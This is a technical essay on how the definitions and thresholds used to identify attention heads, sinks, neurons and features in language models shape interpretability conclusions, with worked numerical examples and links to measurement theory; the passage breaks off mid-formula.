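# How definitions of sinks, neurons, features and heads change interpretability findings

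## What it means to define a component by a measurement

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out which internal parts of a trained neural network, usually a language model, produce which behaviour. They use names such as retrieval heads, attention sinks, knowledge neurons and features for particular concepts. The network itself is a very large collection of numbers without these labels, so to identify a retrieval head, researchers must choose a measurement and decide which readings qualify. Two researchers can choose differently, both for good reasons, and end up giving the same name to different parts.

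Even the list of candidate parts is open to dispute. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) divide interpretability work into three steps: splitting the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. They warn that networks do not split naturally into neurons, heads or layers, because single neurons and heads respond to several unrelated things and some representations may span several layers.

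### The parts of a language model

Most language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one token position at one depth is a hidden state. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and both add their output to the hidden state. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field's methods, write this as

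$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + h_{\text{attn}}^{l} + h_{\text{ffn}}^{l},$$

where $x^l$ is the hidden state entering layer $l$ and the two $h$ terms are the outputs of the blocks. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Because the blocks only ever add to it, one can take a late hidden state apart into the contributions of earlier components, which is a large part of why it makes sense to ask what a single component does.

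The attention block moves information between token positions. It consists of attention heads that run in parallel. Llama-2-7B, which comes up often in this literature, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in all. For each token position, a head computes an attention weight for that position and every earlier one. It compares a "query" projected from the current position's hidden state with a "key" projected from the hidden state of each position being weighted, then rescales the results into positive numbers that add up to 1. The head then mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights and adds the mixture to the current hidden state. A head is said to attend to a token when its weight on that token is high. The weights have to add up to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant to the head, and much of the weight often lands on the first token, whatever that token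 is. A token that draws attention out of proportion to its content is an attention sink.

The feed-forward block processes each position separately, and its units are called neurons. Neuron $j$ has a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. Its activation, $s_j = \sigma(x \cdot k_j)$, measures how well the hidden state $x$ matches the key, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The neuron then adds $s_j v_j$ to the residual stream. Many recent models include an extra gate, but it is still useful to think of a neuron as matching a pattern and writing a result.

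Neurons are awkward units to study because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations, with the directions nearly at right angles to one another. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to recover those directions. It takes a hidden state $x$, computes a much longer vector of activations $a$, and rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from it. Training minimises

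$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|a\|_1 .$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero, so the SAE reconstructs each input using only a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is an SAE feature and $a_j$ is its activation. According to Zhang and colleagues, the dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the hidden state has dimensions. The researcher sets both that size and $\lambda$, so with SAEs the researcher makes some choices before there is any component to score.

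"Feature" is ambiguous. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes a vehicle sense, the thing inside the model that does the representing, from a content sense, what that thing represents. A direction in an SAE dictionary is a vehicle, and the claim that it represents, say, the Golden Gate Bridge needs separate evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, uses "circuit" for larger structures and defines it as a subgraph of the model's computation, with components or features as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges.

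### Four choices behind a label

The term "retrieval head" comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They wanted to know how a model finds one fact in a long document. They hid a sentence (the needle) in unrelated text, asked the model a question about it, and tracked every head while the model wrote its answer. A head copies a needle token, by their definition, if the model is writing that token and the head's highest attention weight falls on the same token inside the needle. The head's score is the share of the needle that it copies,

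$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|},$$

where $k$ is the set of needle tokens and $g_h$ the set of tokens that head $h$ copied. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9.

Wu and colleagues had to choose more than a score formula to identify retrieval heads. They tested each model with three needles, each with its own question and text, at 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens and at 10 depths, which made about 600 tests per model. They then averaged each head's scores across the tests and set the cut-off at 0.1. These four choices (score, input set, aggregation and threshold) make up an identification rule, the complete procedure for picking out a component.

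In the general form given by Zhang and colleagues, the researcher computes a score $s_j = f(o_j)$ for every candidate $o_j$ and keeps either those with $s_j \geq \tau$ or the top $k$. They treat the result as a first screening. If the inputs don't elicit the behaviour, the relevant components stay inactive and the researcher misses them. A component with a high score may also have no effect because a later layer cancels its output.

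For that reason, researchers often follow the measurement with a causal check. In an ablation, the researcher removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero, and sees how the output changes. In activation patching, the researcher replaces the component's activation with the one it had on a different input. Wu and colleagues used ablation. When they masked the 50 top-scoring heads, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50, while masking random heads lowered scores much less.

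A small invented example shows how much each of the four choices matters. Suppose a model has four heads, and a researcher is looking for "name heads", which fetch a person's name from earlier in the text. The researcher scores each head by its attention weight from the last token to the name, using four prompts, two short and two long.

| Head | Short 1 | Short 2 | Long 1 | Long 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
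| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With the mean over all prompts and a threshold of 0.3, the name heads are A and C. Raising the threshold to 0.4 leaves only A. Using each head's highest score instead of its mean, with the threshold still at 0.3, adds B. Dropping the long prompts also adds B, because its mean over the short ones is 0.50. A different score can also change the result. Suppose head C puts 0.55 of its attention on the first token in every prompt, so the name always gets the second-most attention. If the score counts only the most-attended token, like Wu and colleagues' score, C gets zero on every prompt and is no longer a name head.

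Suppose the researcher rereads the prompts and notices that in the first one, the name comes right before the last token. Head B turns out to attend to the preceding token, whatever it is. Most people would say that the rules that counted B were wrong, which raises the question of whether a definition can be wrong.

### Operationalism and construct validity

An operational definition defines a thing by the measurement used to decide whether something counts as one. The physicist Percy Bridgman took the strictest view of such definitions in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), where he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". His reasons were practical. He worked at pressures so high that every existing gauge failed, and he had to establish one new measure after another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts. His favourite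 example was length. We measure a table with a ruler and the distance to the moon by timing a light signal, and Bridgman thought these were two concepts that strictly deserved two names. He would accept a single name if the two methods gave the same numbers wherever both could be used, but he considered this a practical convenience that didn't prove they measured the same thing.

The standard objection is that concepts would multiply endlessly. Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, argued in 1966 that every new way of measuring temperature would create a new concept of temperature, and scientists would lose the simple, connected account they want. Donald Gillies objected that if the method defines the concept, the method is valid by convention, so nobody can sensibly ask whether it is any good. Bridgman himself conceded in 1938 that equating meaning with operations went too far when people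 took the idea out of context.

A strict operationalist would therefore say that nobody made a mistake about head B. "Name-head-by-mean" and "name-head-by-maximum" are separate concepts, and B fits the second. This view usefully forces everyone to state their rule exactly. But it would also make most interpretability papers of little interest, because readers care about retrieval heads as the parts that fetch information and would have little use for a set of heads known only to score above 0.1 on 600 tests.

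Psychologists had the same difficulty with tests of anxiety and intelligence, and Cronbach and Meehl (1955) worked out an alternative in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They define a construct as an attribute that the investigator postulates and assumes will show up in test performance. The test result is evidence about the construct, and it can be misleading. For example, an experimenter may measure hunger as the time since an animal last ate, but someone who thinks of hunger as a need of the tissues will not accept this measure as equivalent, since it ignores how much energy the animal has used.

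Cronbach and Meehl argue that a construct gets its meaning from the web of laws in which it occurs, not from its measurement. They call this web a nomological network, and some of its laws must connect to things one can observe. Their best illustration is temperature, which began as the feeling that some objects are hotter than others. People found that a column of mercury expanded roughly in step with the feeling, that observers agreed better about the mercury than about the feeling, and that regularities such as melting points were clearer when measured with a thermometer. Eventually kinetic theory explained why the mercury expands. By then people could use the thermometer to correct the sense of touch, which had been the original standard. This account also addresses Bridgman's example of the moon and the table. Physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a laboratory,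 with no method of measurement in common, because one theory ties both methods to the same quantity.

Retrieval heads fit this picture fairly well. The construct is something like "a head that carries needed information from far back in the text to the answer", and the copy score and the masking experiment provide two kinds of evidence that a head fits it. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) objects that the copy score may miss heads that retrieve by meaning, for example when the model paraphrases a passage or reasons over it. This objection makes sense only if being a retrieval head means more than having a high copy score.

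Construct validity also has a weakness, which Cronbach and Meehl admit. When two tests of the same construct disagree, the disagreement doesn't show whether the fault lies in one test, the other, or the construct. A construct's meaning is also loose when few known laws involve it. Interpretability is in roughly this position, with many scores and few established laws to connect them. Agreement between rules that work in different ways is therefore useful, and one might also run a study under every reasonable rule and report all the results, which is called multiverse analysis.

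Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They set out five principles for inferring mechanisms, all resting on a "Principle 0" that mechanistic inference depends on measurement. They cite Bridgman and ask researchers to consider, before inferring anything, how much of an interpretation comes from the way they measured. One of their examples is activation patching, whose results can vary with how the experimenter corrupts the input and which output metric they use.

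### Five kinds of conclusion

Changing the rule that defines a component affects some of a paper's conclusions more than others. A definition can affect five kinds of conclusion: whether a kind of component exists, how many there are, where they are in the network, what they do, and how two models or two stages of training compare. Wu and colleagues draw all five about retrieval heads. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) studies how a common method of encoding token order affects these heads, and it gives a first idea of how each kind of conclusion holds up when the rule changes. Bayram used a lighter score, which measures how often a head's highest attention weight at the answer position falls on the needle, and redid parts of the analysis with a stricter copy score.

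Existence is the easiest conclusion to reach, and sometimes the definition guarantees it. A top-$k$ rule returns $k$ heads from any network, including an untrained one, so a claim of existence needs evidence from outside the rule. Wu and colleagues provide some by showing that between 45% and 73% of heads in their models never copy and so score exactly zero, which makes the high scorers stand out. Bayram's different score also finds a small group of heads, 4% to 9% of the total, in all four models of the main comparison.

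The number of retrieval heads is much less stable. Wu and colleagues report that 3% to 6% of heads score above 0.1. If 45% to 73% score zero, then 27% to 55% score above zero, and a researcher who counted any copying at all would call retrieval heads common. Bayram kept the threshold at 0.1 and still found between 81 and 95 retrieval heads in OLMo-2-7B, depending on the lengths of the test texts.

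In Bayram's study, the location of retrieval heads is the result least consistent across scores. When applied to the same model, the lighter and stricter scores mostly pick different heads. Of all the heads that either score selects, both select 47% in OLMo-2-7B and only 22% in Qwen2.5-7B. Which heads a paper identifies as retrieval heads in Qwen therefore depends a good deal on the score it uses.

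The conclusion about what the heads do seems better supported. Masking the 87 heads that Bayram detected in OLMo-2-7B reduced accuracy on the needle test from 1.00 to 0.00, while masking 87 random heads had no effect. This agrees with what Wu and colleagues found using their own score on other models. It shows that the selected set contains heads that are necessary for this task, but other heads may matter too, as Bayram notes. Papers often word their claims more strongly than this. In *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them, for example when a successful patching experiment is presented as a finding about "the" circuit.

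A comparison between two models depends on all the measurement choices above, once for each model. Wu and colleagues correlate head scores between models and find values above 0.8 between a base model and its fine-tuned descendants, but below 0.1 between model families. This method has the advantage of needing no threshold. However, the low correlation between families is weak evidence that their heads work differently, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary in separately trained models, and two networks with identical machinery could still show no correlation. Bayram compares how strongly retrieval heads and other heads use the dimensions of their queries, and finds a positive difference in OLMo-2-7B and a negative one in Qwen2.5-7B. Both signs stay the same under the stricter score, even though the two scores select few of the same heads. Bayram also counts 47 retrieval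 heads in LLaMA-3.1-8B and 42 in LLaMA-2-7B, and calls the result directional only. That caution seems right, because a gap of five heads is small compared with the change of 14 in OLMo-2-7B's count when the test texts changed.

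## How thresholds and averages alone can reverse a comparison

Researchers who use the same score and inputs to compare two models still have to turn hundreds of head scores into one number per model, and how they do this can change which model ranks higher. The worked examples below show this with simple arithmetic on invented numbers. Real measurements appear with their source.

### Means and shares

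Suppose two models have ten heads each, and each head gets a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly it attends to the first token. In model A, four heads score 0.9 and six score 0. In model B, all ten score 0.35.

| Summary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Share of heads above 0.3 | 40% | 100% |
| Share of heads above 0.4 | 40% | 0% |

By mean score, models A and B are about equal. With a threshold of 0.3, every head in B shows the behaviour, but only a minority of heads in A do. With a threshold of 0.4, no head in B does. All three results are correctly calculated from the same twenty scores.

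The mean and the share have an exact relationship. For scores between 0 and 1, the mean is the area under the curve that plots the share of heads above a threshold $\tau$ against $\tau$:

$$\bar{s} = \int_0^1 P(s > \tau)\, d\tau .$$

Model A's share stays at 40% for every threshold below 0.9, so its mean is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Model B's share is 100% until the threshold reaches 0.35 and then drops to zero, so the two curves cross at 0.35. When curves cross, the ranking depends on the threshold. If one model's curve never fell below the other's, no threshold could reverse the ranking, and the mean would agree with it. Plotting the whole curve takes little effort and shows readers whether the ranking depends on the threshold.

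### Fixed cut-offs and top percentages

Researchers who distrust fixed cut-offs may instead take the top few percent of heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) tracks the mean score of the top 2% of heads through training in seven models from Pythia, a family of open models with saved training checkpoints. This is a reasonable way to follow the strongest heads, but a top-$k$ rule can't be used to count how many strong heads a model has. The top 2% is always about 20 heads in a model with 1,024 and two or three in a model with 128, whatever their scores.

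A threshold computed from the data can have the same effect, but it is harder to notice. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) counts a head as active when the length of its output vector exceeds the median over all samples, positions, layers and heads. About half of all readings exceed that median in any model, so the resulting ratio can show where the active heads are concentrated, but not how active the model is overall.

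With an absolute threshold, the number of items that pass can vary, but it depends on the scale of the score. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives each token a weight of 0.1 in a 10-token input and 0.001 in a 1,000-token input. A weight of 0.1 is therefore average in the shorter input and 100 times the average in the longer one.

Dividing by a baseline helps with this, but it still leaves a cut-off to choose. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) scores each head by its attention to a target position relative to its attention elsewhere. One target is the pattern of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Pythia 1B has three induction heads if the cut-off is 50 times the baseline, six if it is 30 times, and 33 (25.8% of its 128 heads) if it is the noise floor, the 99th percentile of the scores expected without any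 real pattern. The paper defends the 50-fold cut-off as a uniform default, but acknowledges that the best value differs between models and that the full causal circuit in Pythia 1B is the six heads that reach 30 times the baseline.

### Averaging over layers

Researchers often summarise heads by layer before they summarise the model. For example, two more invented models, C and D, have 32 layers each. In model C, 90% of the heads qualify in 8 of the layers and none qualify elsewhere, so the mean over layers is 22.5% and the maximum is 90%. In model D, 30% qualify in every layer, so the mean and the maximum are both 30%. D ranks higher by the mean and C by the maximum. The mean is better for measuring how common the heads are, and the maximum is better for checking whether any layer specialises in them.

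Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, classified heads in three models of about a billion active parameters and counted how many in each layer attend mainly to the first token. At the end of training, the first four layers of Pythia 1B have no such heads, while all eight heads in the fifth layer qualify. OLMo 1B has none in its first two layers, but all 16 heads qualify in several later layers. The two models tie at 100% when compared by the layer with the highest share of these heads. Adding up Xu's counts across all layers gives 74 of 128 heads (58%) in Pythia and 207 of 256 (81%) in OLMo.

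This clumping also affects how much evidence the heads provide. Heads in the same layer read the same hidden states and train side by side, so 1,024 heads aren't 1,024 independent observations. Medical researchers have the same problem when they sample patients by clinic. As *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains, if all patients within a clinic were identical, there would be no point in measuring more than one of them. The usual correction is the design effect,

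$$D = 1 + (m - 1)\,r ,$$

where $m$ is the number of units in each cluster and $r$, the intra-cluster correlation, measures how alike they are. $D$ is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate. With 32 heads per layer and $r = 0.1$, it comes to 4.1, so 1,024 heads carry the information of about 250. Suppose that 40% of heads qualify in one such model and 45% in another. If the heads were independent, the difference would be 2.3 standard errors and would pass the usual significance test. With the correction it is 1.1 standard errors and doesn't pass.

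A correlation of 0.1 may well be too low. An analysis of variance on Xu's final counts gives about 0.5 for Pythia 1B and 0.7 for OLMo 1B, which makes Pythia's 128 heads equivalent to about 29 independent ones and OLMo's 256 to about 22. Part of this correlation comes from early layers with no qualifying heads, and a researcher could model depth directly instead of treating it as noise. The correction matters only for claims that go beyond the network being studied. The figure of 207 heads in OLMo 1B's last checkpoint is a complete count, so it has no sampling error. For a claim about models trained in the same way, several training runs would be much better evidence than extra heads from a single run.

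### Jumps that come from the cut-off

Thresholds can also make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose the scores of 100 heads rise together from 0.05 to 0.35 over 30 equal steps of training, and a head counts only if its score exceeds 0.3. After step 25 every head scores exactly 0.30, so the count is still 0. The next step raises each score by 0.01, and the count jumps to 100. If the scores were instead spread evenly within 0.05 on either side of the common score, the count would take ten steps to climb from 0 to 100. The steepness of the curve therefore depends heavily on how similar the heads' scores are.

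Researchers debated this problem for whole models in 2023. Wei et al. (2022) had described "emergent abilities", which are absent in small language models, present in large ones, and impossible to predict by extrapolating from the small ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) proposed that the metric produced many of these jumps. For example, suppose a sum has a five-digit answer that counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, and digits are independent, its accuracy rises from 0.03 to 0.17 to 0.59, while the expected number of wrong digits falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

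Schaeffer and colleagues found that the GPT-3 family's accuracy on arithmetic jumped with model size, while the number of tokens that separated the model's answer from the right one fell smoothly. When they added test questions, they found that even the small models scored above chance. They also looked at the emergent abilities that others had claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. Over 92% of these appeared under two metrics, both all-or-nothing. Finally, they deliberately produced a similar jump by training small networks to compress and reconstruct images, then counting the images with an error below a cut-off. As the networks grew, the average error fell smoothly but the count rose sharply. Researchers use the same procedure when they count attention heads above a threshold.

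Schaeffer and colleagues said that real emergent abilities might still exist, and later work supports that caution. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) repeated the test on multiple-choice benchmarks with continuous measures, including the probability of the correct answer. Performance still began to improve only once the model's training loss had dropped below a certain value. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticizes the way Schaeffer and colleagues detected jumps, which was to check whether an emergence score passed a cut-off. Four models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get a score of 8.5, which is below the cut-off, although most people would see a jump.

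Averages can have the opposite effect and hide real jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to do addition, using hundreds of random seeds. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could handle longer sums than those in training and one that mostly couldn't. The most common result jumped at a certain size, while the mean over runs rose much more smoothly. The two groups also appeared with a continuous measure of error. Averaging over heads can hide jumps too. If 100 heads each jump from 0.05 to 0.35, one after another, their mean rises in a straight line.

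*Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. There is evidence that the jump for induction heads is real, because the top-2% averages in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* involve no threshold on the score and still rise sharply early in training. Xu's results on attention to the first token are harder to judge. In OLMo 1B, the share of first-token heads rises from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints, while in Pythia 1B and OLMoE it climbs gradually. Xu used the same threshold for all three models, so the threshold can't be the whole explanation. But OLMo 1B's scores might lie closer together, as in the invented example, and the two checkpoints are 147 billion tokens of training apart. Plotting the median score over the same checkpoints would largely settle whether the jump is real.

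### What a cut-off costs, and when it makes sense

Statisticians have advised for decades against dichotomisation, which means turning a continuous measurement into two categories. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) gives a simulated example with 50 observations of two related variables. Their correlation is 0.30 and statistically significant, but after one variable is split at its median, it drops to 0.21 and is no longer significant. On average, a median split reduces statistical power as much as discarding 36% of the sample. Power falls because the split discards information about the size of differences. For example, a threshold of 0.3 for heads puts scores of 0.29 and 0.31 in different categories but scores of 0.31 and 0.95 in the same one.

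Splitting scores at a cutoff weakens their correlation with other measures, and the loss grows as the cutoff moves away from the middle. Rules for attention heads usually place the cutoff far from the middle. If scores are normally distributed, a cutoff with 5% of cases above it shrinks a correlation to 47% of its true size, by the formula that MacCallum and colleagues use. Head scores are rarely normally distributed, so this is only a rough guide.

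A cut-off can make a relationship look stronger by chance. When MacCallum and colleagues simulated samples of 50 with a true correlation of 0.3, the median split increased the observed correlation in 24% of them. A researcher who tries several cut-offs and keeps the one with the clearest result will therefore tend to exaggerate the relationship. For this reason, Altman (1991), in *Categorising continuous variables*, a letter about cancer studies, insisted on choosing the categories without looking at the data.

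MacCallum and colleagues accept dichotomisation in two situations, both of which they consider rare. The first is when the cases form two distinct groups with a clear dividing point, and the researcher has tested for this instead of assuming it. Zhao and colleagues used one such test, Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of values departs from the best-fitting distribution with a single peak. In model A from the start of this section, the scores form two clusters, and any threshold from 0 up to just below 0.9 selects the same four heads. In model B the scores form only one cluster, and the threshold selects either all of the heads or none, depending on where it is set.

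The second situation is a count with many cases at zero, such as cigarettes smoked per day, where a cut at zero separates non-smokers from smokers. Retrieval scores are rather similar, since many are exactly zero, but that would justify only a cut at zero. Wu and colleagues' threshold is higher and divides the heads that do copy, which the smoking example doesn't justify.

*Breaking up is Hard to Do* (Streiner, 2002) also allows a split when the relationship between two variables is nonlinear. MacCallum and colleagues disagree because a split hides the shape of the curve, and they recommend fitting the curve instead. Fitting the curve also seems better for studying how a head's score relates to the damage from removing it.

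Categorising also has a practical purpose. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* points out that doctors need categories to make decisions, even though the statistical analysis doesn't. An ablation experiment likewise needs a list of heads to remove, so researchers have to choose a threshold. They can still publish every head's score so that readers can apply a different one.

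## Attention sinks: which tokens and heads count

Researchers use at least six rules to identify attention sinks. The rules differ in their scores, thresholds and ways of averaging, and two of them don't use attention weights.

Xiao et al. (2023) named attention sinks while trying to run language models on endless streams of text. A model can save memory by keeping only the most recent tokens in view. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) recounts that perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens dropped out of view. Keeping four initial tokens brought it back down, although those tokens carried almost no meaning.

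According to *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025), Xiao et al. traced the effect to the requirement that a head's attention weights add up to 1. The first token is a convenient place for unneeded attention because every later position can attend to it. An experiment by Rizwan and colleagues fits this account. They trained the same small network either to predict every token or only to answer a question at the end. The first token received 32% of attention in the first case and 5% in the second, where most positions had nothing to predict.

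A survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), counts a token with high attention as a sink only if it also carries little information. Most rules measure only attention, so they could also pick out a token that many heads attend to because it carries useful information.

### Six rules

The most common rule is the sink rate, introduced by Gu et al. (2025). Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, write it in two steps. In head $h$ of layer $l$, the score of the token at position $j$ is the average attention it receives from itself and all later positions,

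$$s_j^{l,h} = \frac{\alpha_{j,j}^{l,h} + \alpha_{j+1,j}^{l,h} + \dots + \alpha_{T,j}^{l,h}}{T-j+1},$$

where $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ and $T$ is the length of the text. The sink rate is the share of heads whose score exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, usually 0.3:

$$\text{Sink}_j^{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{1}\left(s_j^{l,h} > \epsilon\right).$$

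Here $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ is the number of heads per layer, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Most papers report the rate for the first token only. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) adapts the formula to Mamba, a kind of language model without attention heads. It counts channels instead of heads, using attention-like weights implied by the model's equations, and samples 200 of the 4,096 channels in each layer. A sink rate for Mamba therefore describes different parts of the model from a sink rate for a transformer, though the formulas look alike.

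Rizwan and colleagues use the mean attention to the first token, which needs no threshold:

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{LH(T-1)}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\alpha_{t,1}^{l,h}.$$

The averages start at position 2 because the first token can attend only to itself, and they include only layers with ordinary attention. The mean and the rate can rank two models differently, as with models A and B in the previous section.

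Other rules allow sinks at positions other than the first. In *Surgery* (2026), the sink is the token that receives the most attention from the others. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, apply this idea to each head separately. They compute $m_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i A_{i,j}$, the average attention that token $j$ receives from all $N$ positions, and keep the $k$ tokens with the highest values. This always returns a sink, even from a head that spreads its attention evenly. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), a sink's average must be significantly larger than is typical for other tokens, but the paper sets no fixed cut-off.

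Under the survey's formal rule, a token counts as a sink only if the total attention it receives is larger than the average total by a factor such as 1,000. The attention weights from each position add up to 1, so the average total is also 1, and no token's total can exceed the number of tokens in the text. With a factor of 1,000, a text of fewer than 1,000 tokens can't contain a sink.

Column-sum concentration measures how unevenly a head distributes its attention over tokens. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, take each token's share of all the attention, $\hat{c}_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i A_{i,j}$, and compute

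$$C = 1 + \frac{1}{\log T}\sum_j \hat{c}_j \log \hat{c}_j .$$

$C$ is 0 if all tokens receive equal shares of attention and 1 if a single token receives all of it. Four invented heads applied to a 64-token text show how $C$ differs from the first-token rules. For simplicity, the figures ignore that early positions can't attend to later tokens.

| Head | Where its attention goes | Mean to first token | Counts towards first-token sink rate | $C$ |
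|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Half to the first token, the rest evenly | 0.50 | Yes | 0.34 |
| Q | A quarter each to four tokens, including the first | 0.25 | No | 0.67 |
| R | 0.8 to a comma, the rest evenly | 0.00 | No | 0.68 |
| S | From each token to itself | 0.00 | No | 0.00 |

Only head P counts as a sink at the usual threshold, even though Q and R concentrate their attention more than P does. OLMo-2 often concentrates its attention on punctuation, so a low first-token sink rate doesn't mean that the model lacks sinks. Blayney and colleagues therefore needed a measure that also covers heads like Q and R.

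The last two rules look at hidden states. Mingjie Sun and colleagues (2024) call a value in a hidden state a massive activation if it exceeds both 100 and 1,000 times the median size of the values in its layer. Researchers use this to find sinks because the two usually occur at the same tokens. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, write the condition for a token with hidden state $x_i$ as

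$$\max_{d}\,|x_i[d]| > \max\left(100,\; 1000 \times \text{median}\,|z|\right),$$

where $d$ runs over the coordinates of the hidden state and $z$ over all the values in the layer. They compare it with a rule from work on models that read images. The visual-sink rule looks only at a fixed set $S$ of coordinates and divides by the token's own root-mean-square value:

$$\max_{d \in S}\;\frac{|x_i[d]|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d'=1}^{D} x_i[d']^2}} \geq 20,$$

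where $D$ is the number of coordinates.

### Which tokens the rules pick out

Yoo and colleagues applied both hidden-state rules to Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that takes in video, audio and text together. Most tokens in the deep layers counted as sinks under the visual rule, whereas the massive-activation rule typically gave one sink per layer. When the model was asked whether a helicopter was visible, the visual rule's sinks included tokens that showed the helicopter.

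The formula helps explain this. Hidden states in this model have 3,584 coordinates, so a token passes the threshold of 20 if a single coordinate in the fixed set accounts for at least 400/3,584, or about 11%, of its squared length. Every token could pass. Yoo and colleagues also found that the coordinates in the fixed set take unusually large values for many tokens, not only for sinks. They prefer the massive-activation rule partly because it gives few and stable sinks. That argument would be circular if the question were how common sinks are. The helicopter is better evidence against the visual rule, because it is the kind of informative token that the survey's definition excludes.

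Rules that define a sink as the first token fail in image generators. Wu and Summa studied Stable Diffusion 3, a diffusion transformer, which turns noise into a picture over many steps. Every position can attend to every other, so the first has no special status. In the three layers they examined, the first token was the most-attended one in less than 0.2% of cases. The most-attended token was usually near the start of the text prompt, which comes after the image in the model's input. A researcher who measured attention only to the first position would wrongly conclude that the model has no sinks.

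The usual threshold of 0.3, or 30% of the attention, would also be a problem in this model. In the middle layer, where attention was most concentrated, the top token of an average head received 9.5%, far below the threshold. That is still at least 400 times an even share, because the input has more than 4,000 positions.

In language models, "the first token" can mean the special beginning-of-sequence marker that many models put before the text, or whichever token is in the first position. Kiya and colleagues tested which of these the sink depends on by swapping the marker with the sixteenth token. After the swap, 92% of heads in Llama-2-7B had a sink at the first position and 76% had one at the marker's new position (a head can count for both). In Mistral-7B the figures were 17% and 64%, so the marker mattered much more than the position in that model.

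The choice of input can therefore change a comparison between models. With the marker, the first-token sink rate is 93% in Llama-2-7B and 98% in Mistral-7B. Without it, Llama-2-7B stays at 93% and Mistral-7B drops to 3%. A paper that reports a sink rate needs to state whether its prompts began with the marker.

Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, found sinks that depend on depth as well as position, which they call secondary sinks. In DeepSeek-14B, the tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 of a long chain of reasoning behaved normally up to layer 22 and then became sinks. Secondary sinks mostly arise in middle layers, draw less attention than the first token and last 2 to 22 layers. Only six of the 11 model families in the study had them, all from the Qwen line.

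One study first identified sinks by thresholding attention weights. It switched to a faster rule after finding that a sink's hidden state points in nearly the same direction as that of the beginning-of-sequence token. The new rule counts a token as a sink if the cosine similarity between the two hidden states exceeds 0.95. This works well for finding more sinks of the same type, but it misses any sink whose hidden state points in a different direction.

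To measure a sink's strength, Wong and colleagues averaged its score over the heads of each layer separately:

$$\text{score}_k^{l} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{1}{T-k}\sum_{t=k}^{T-1} a_{t,k}^{l,h},$$

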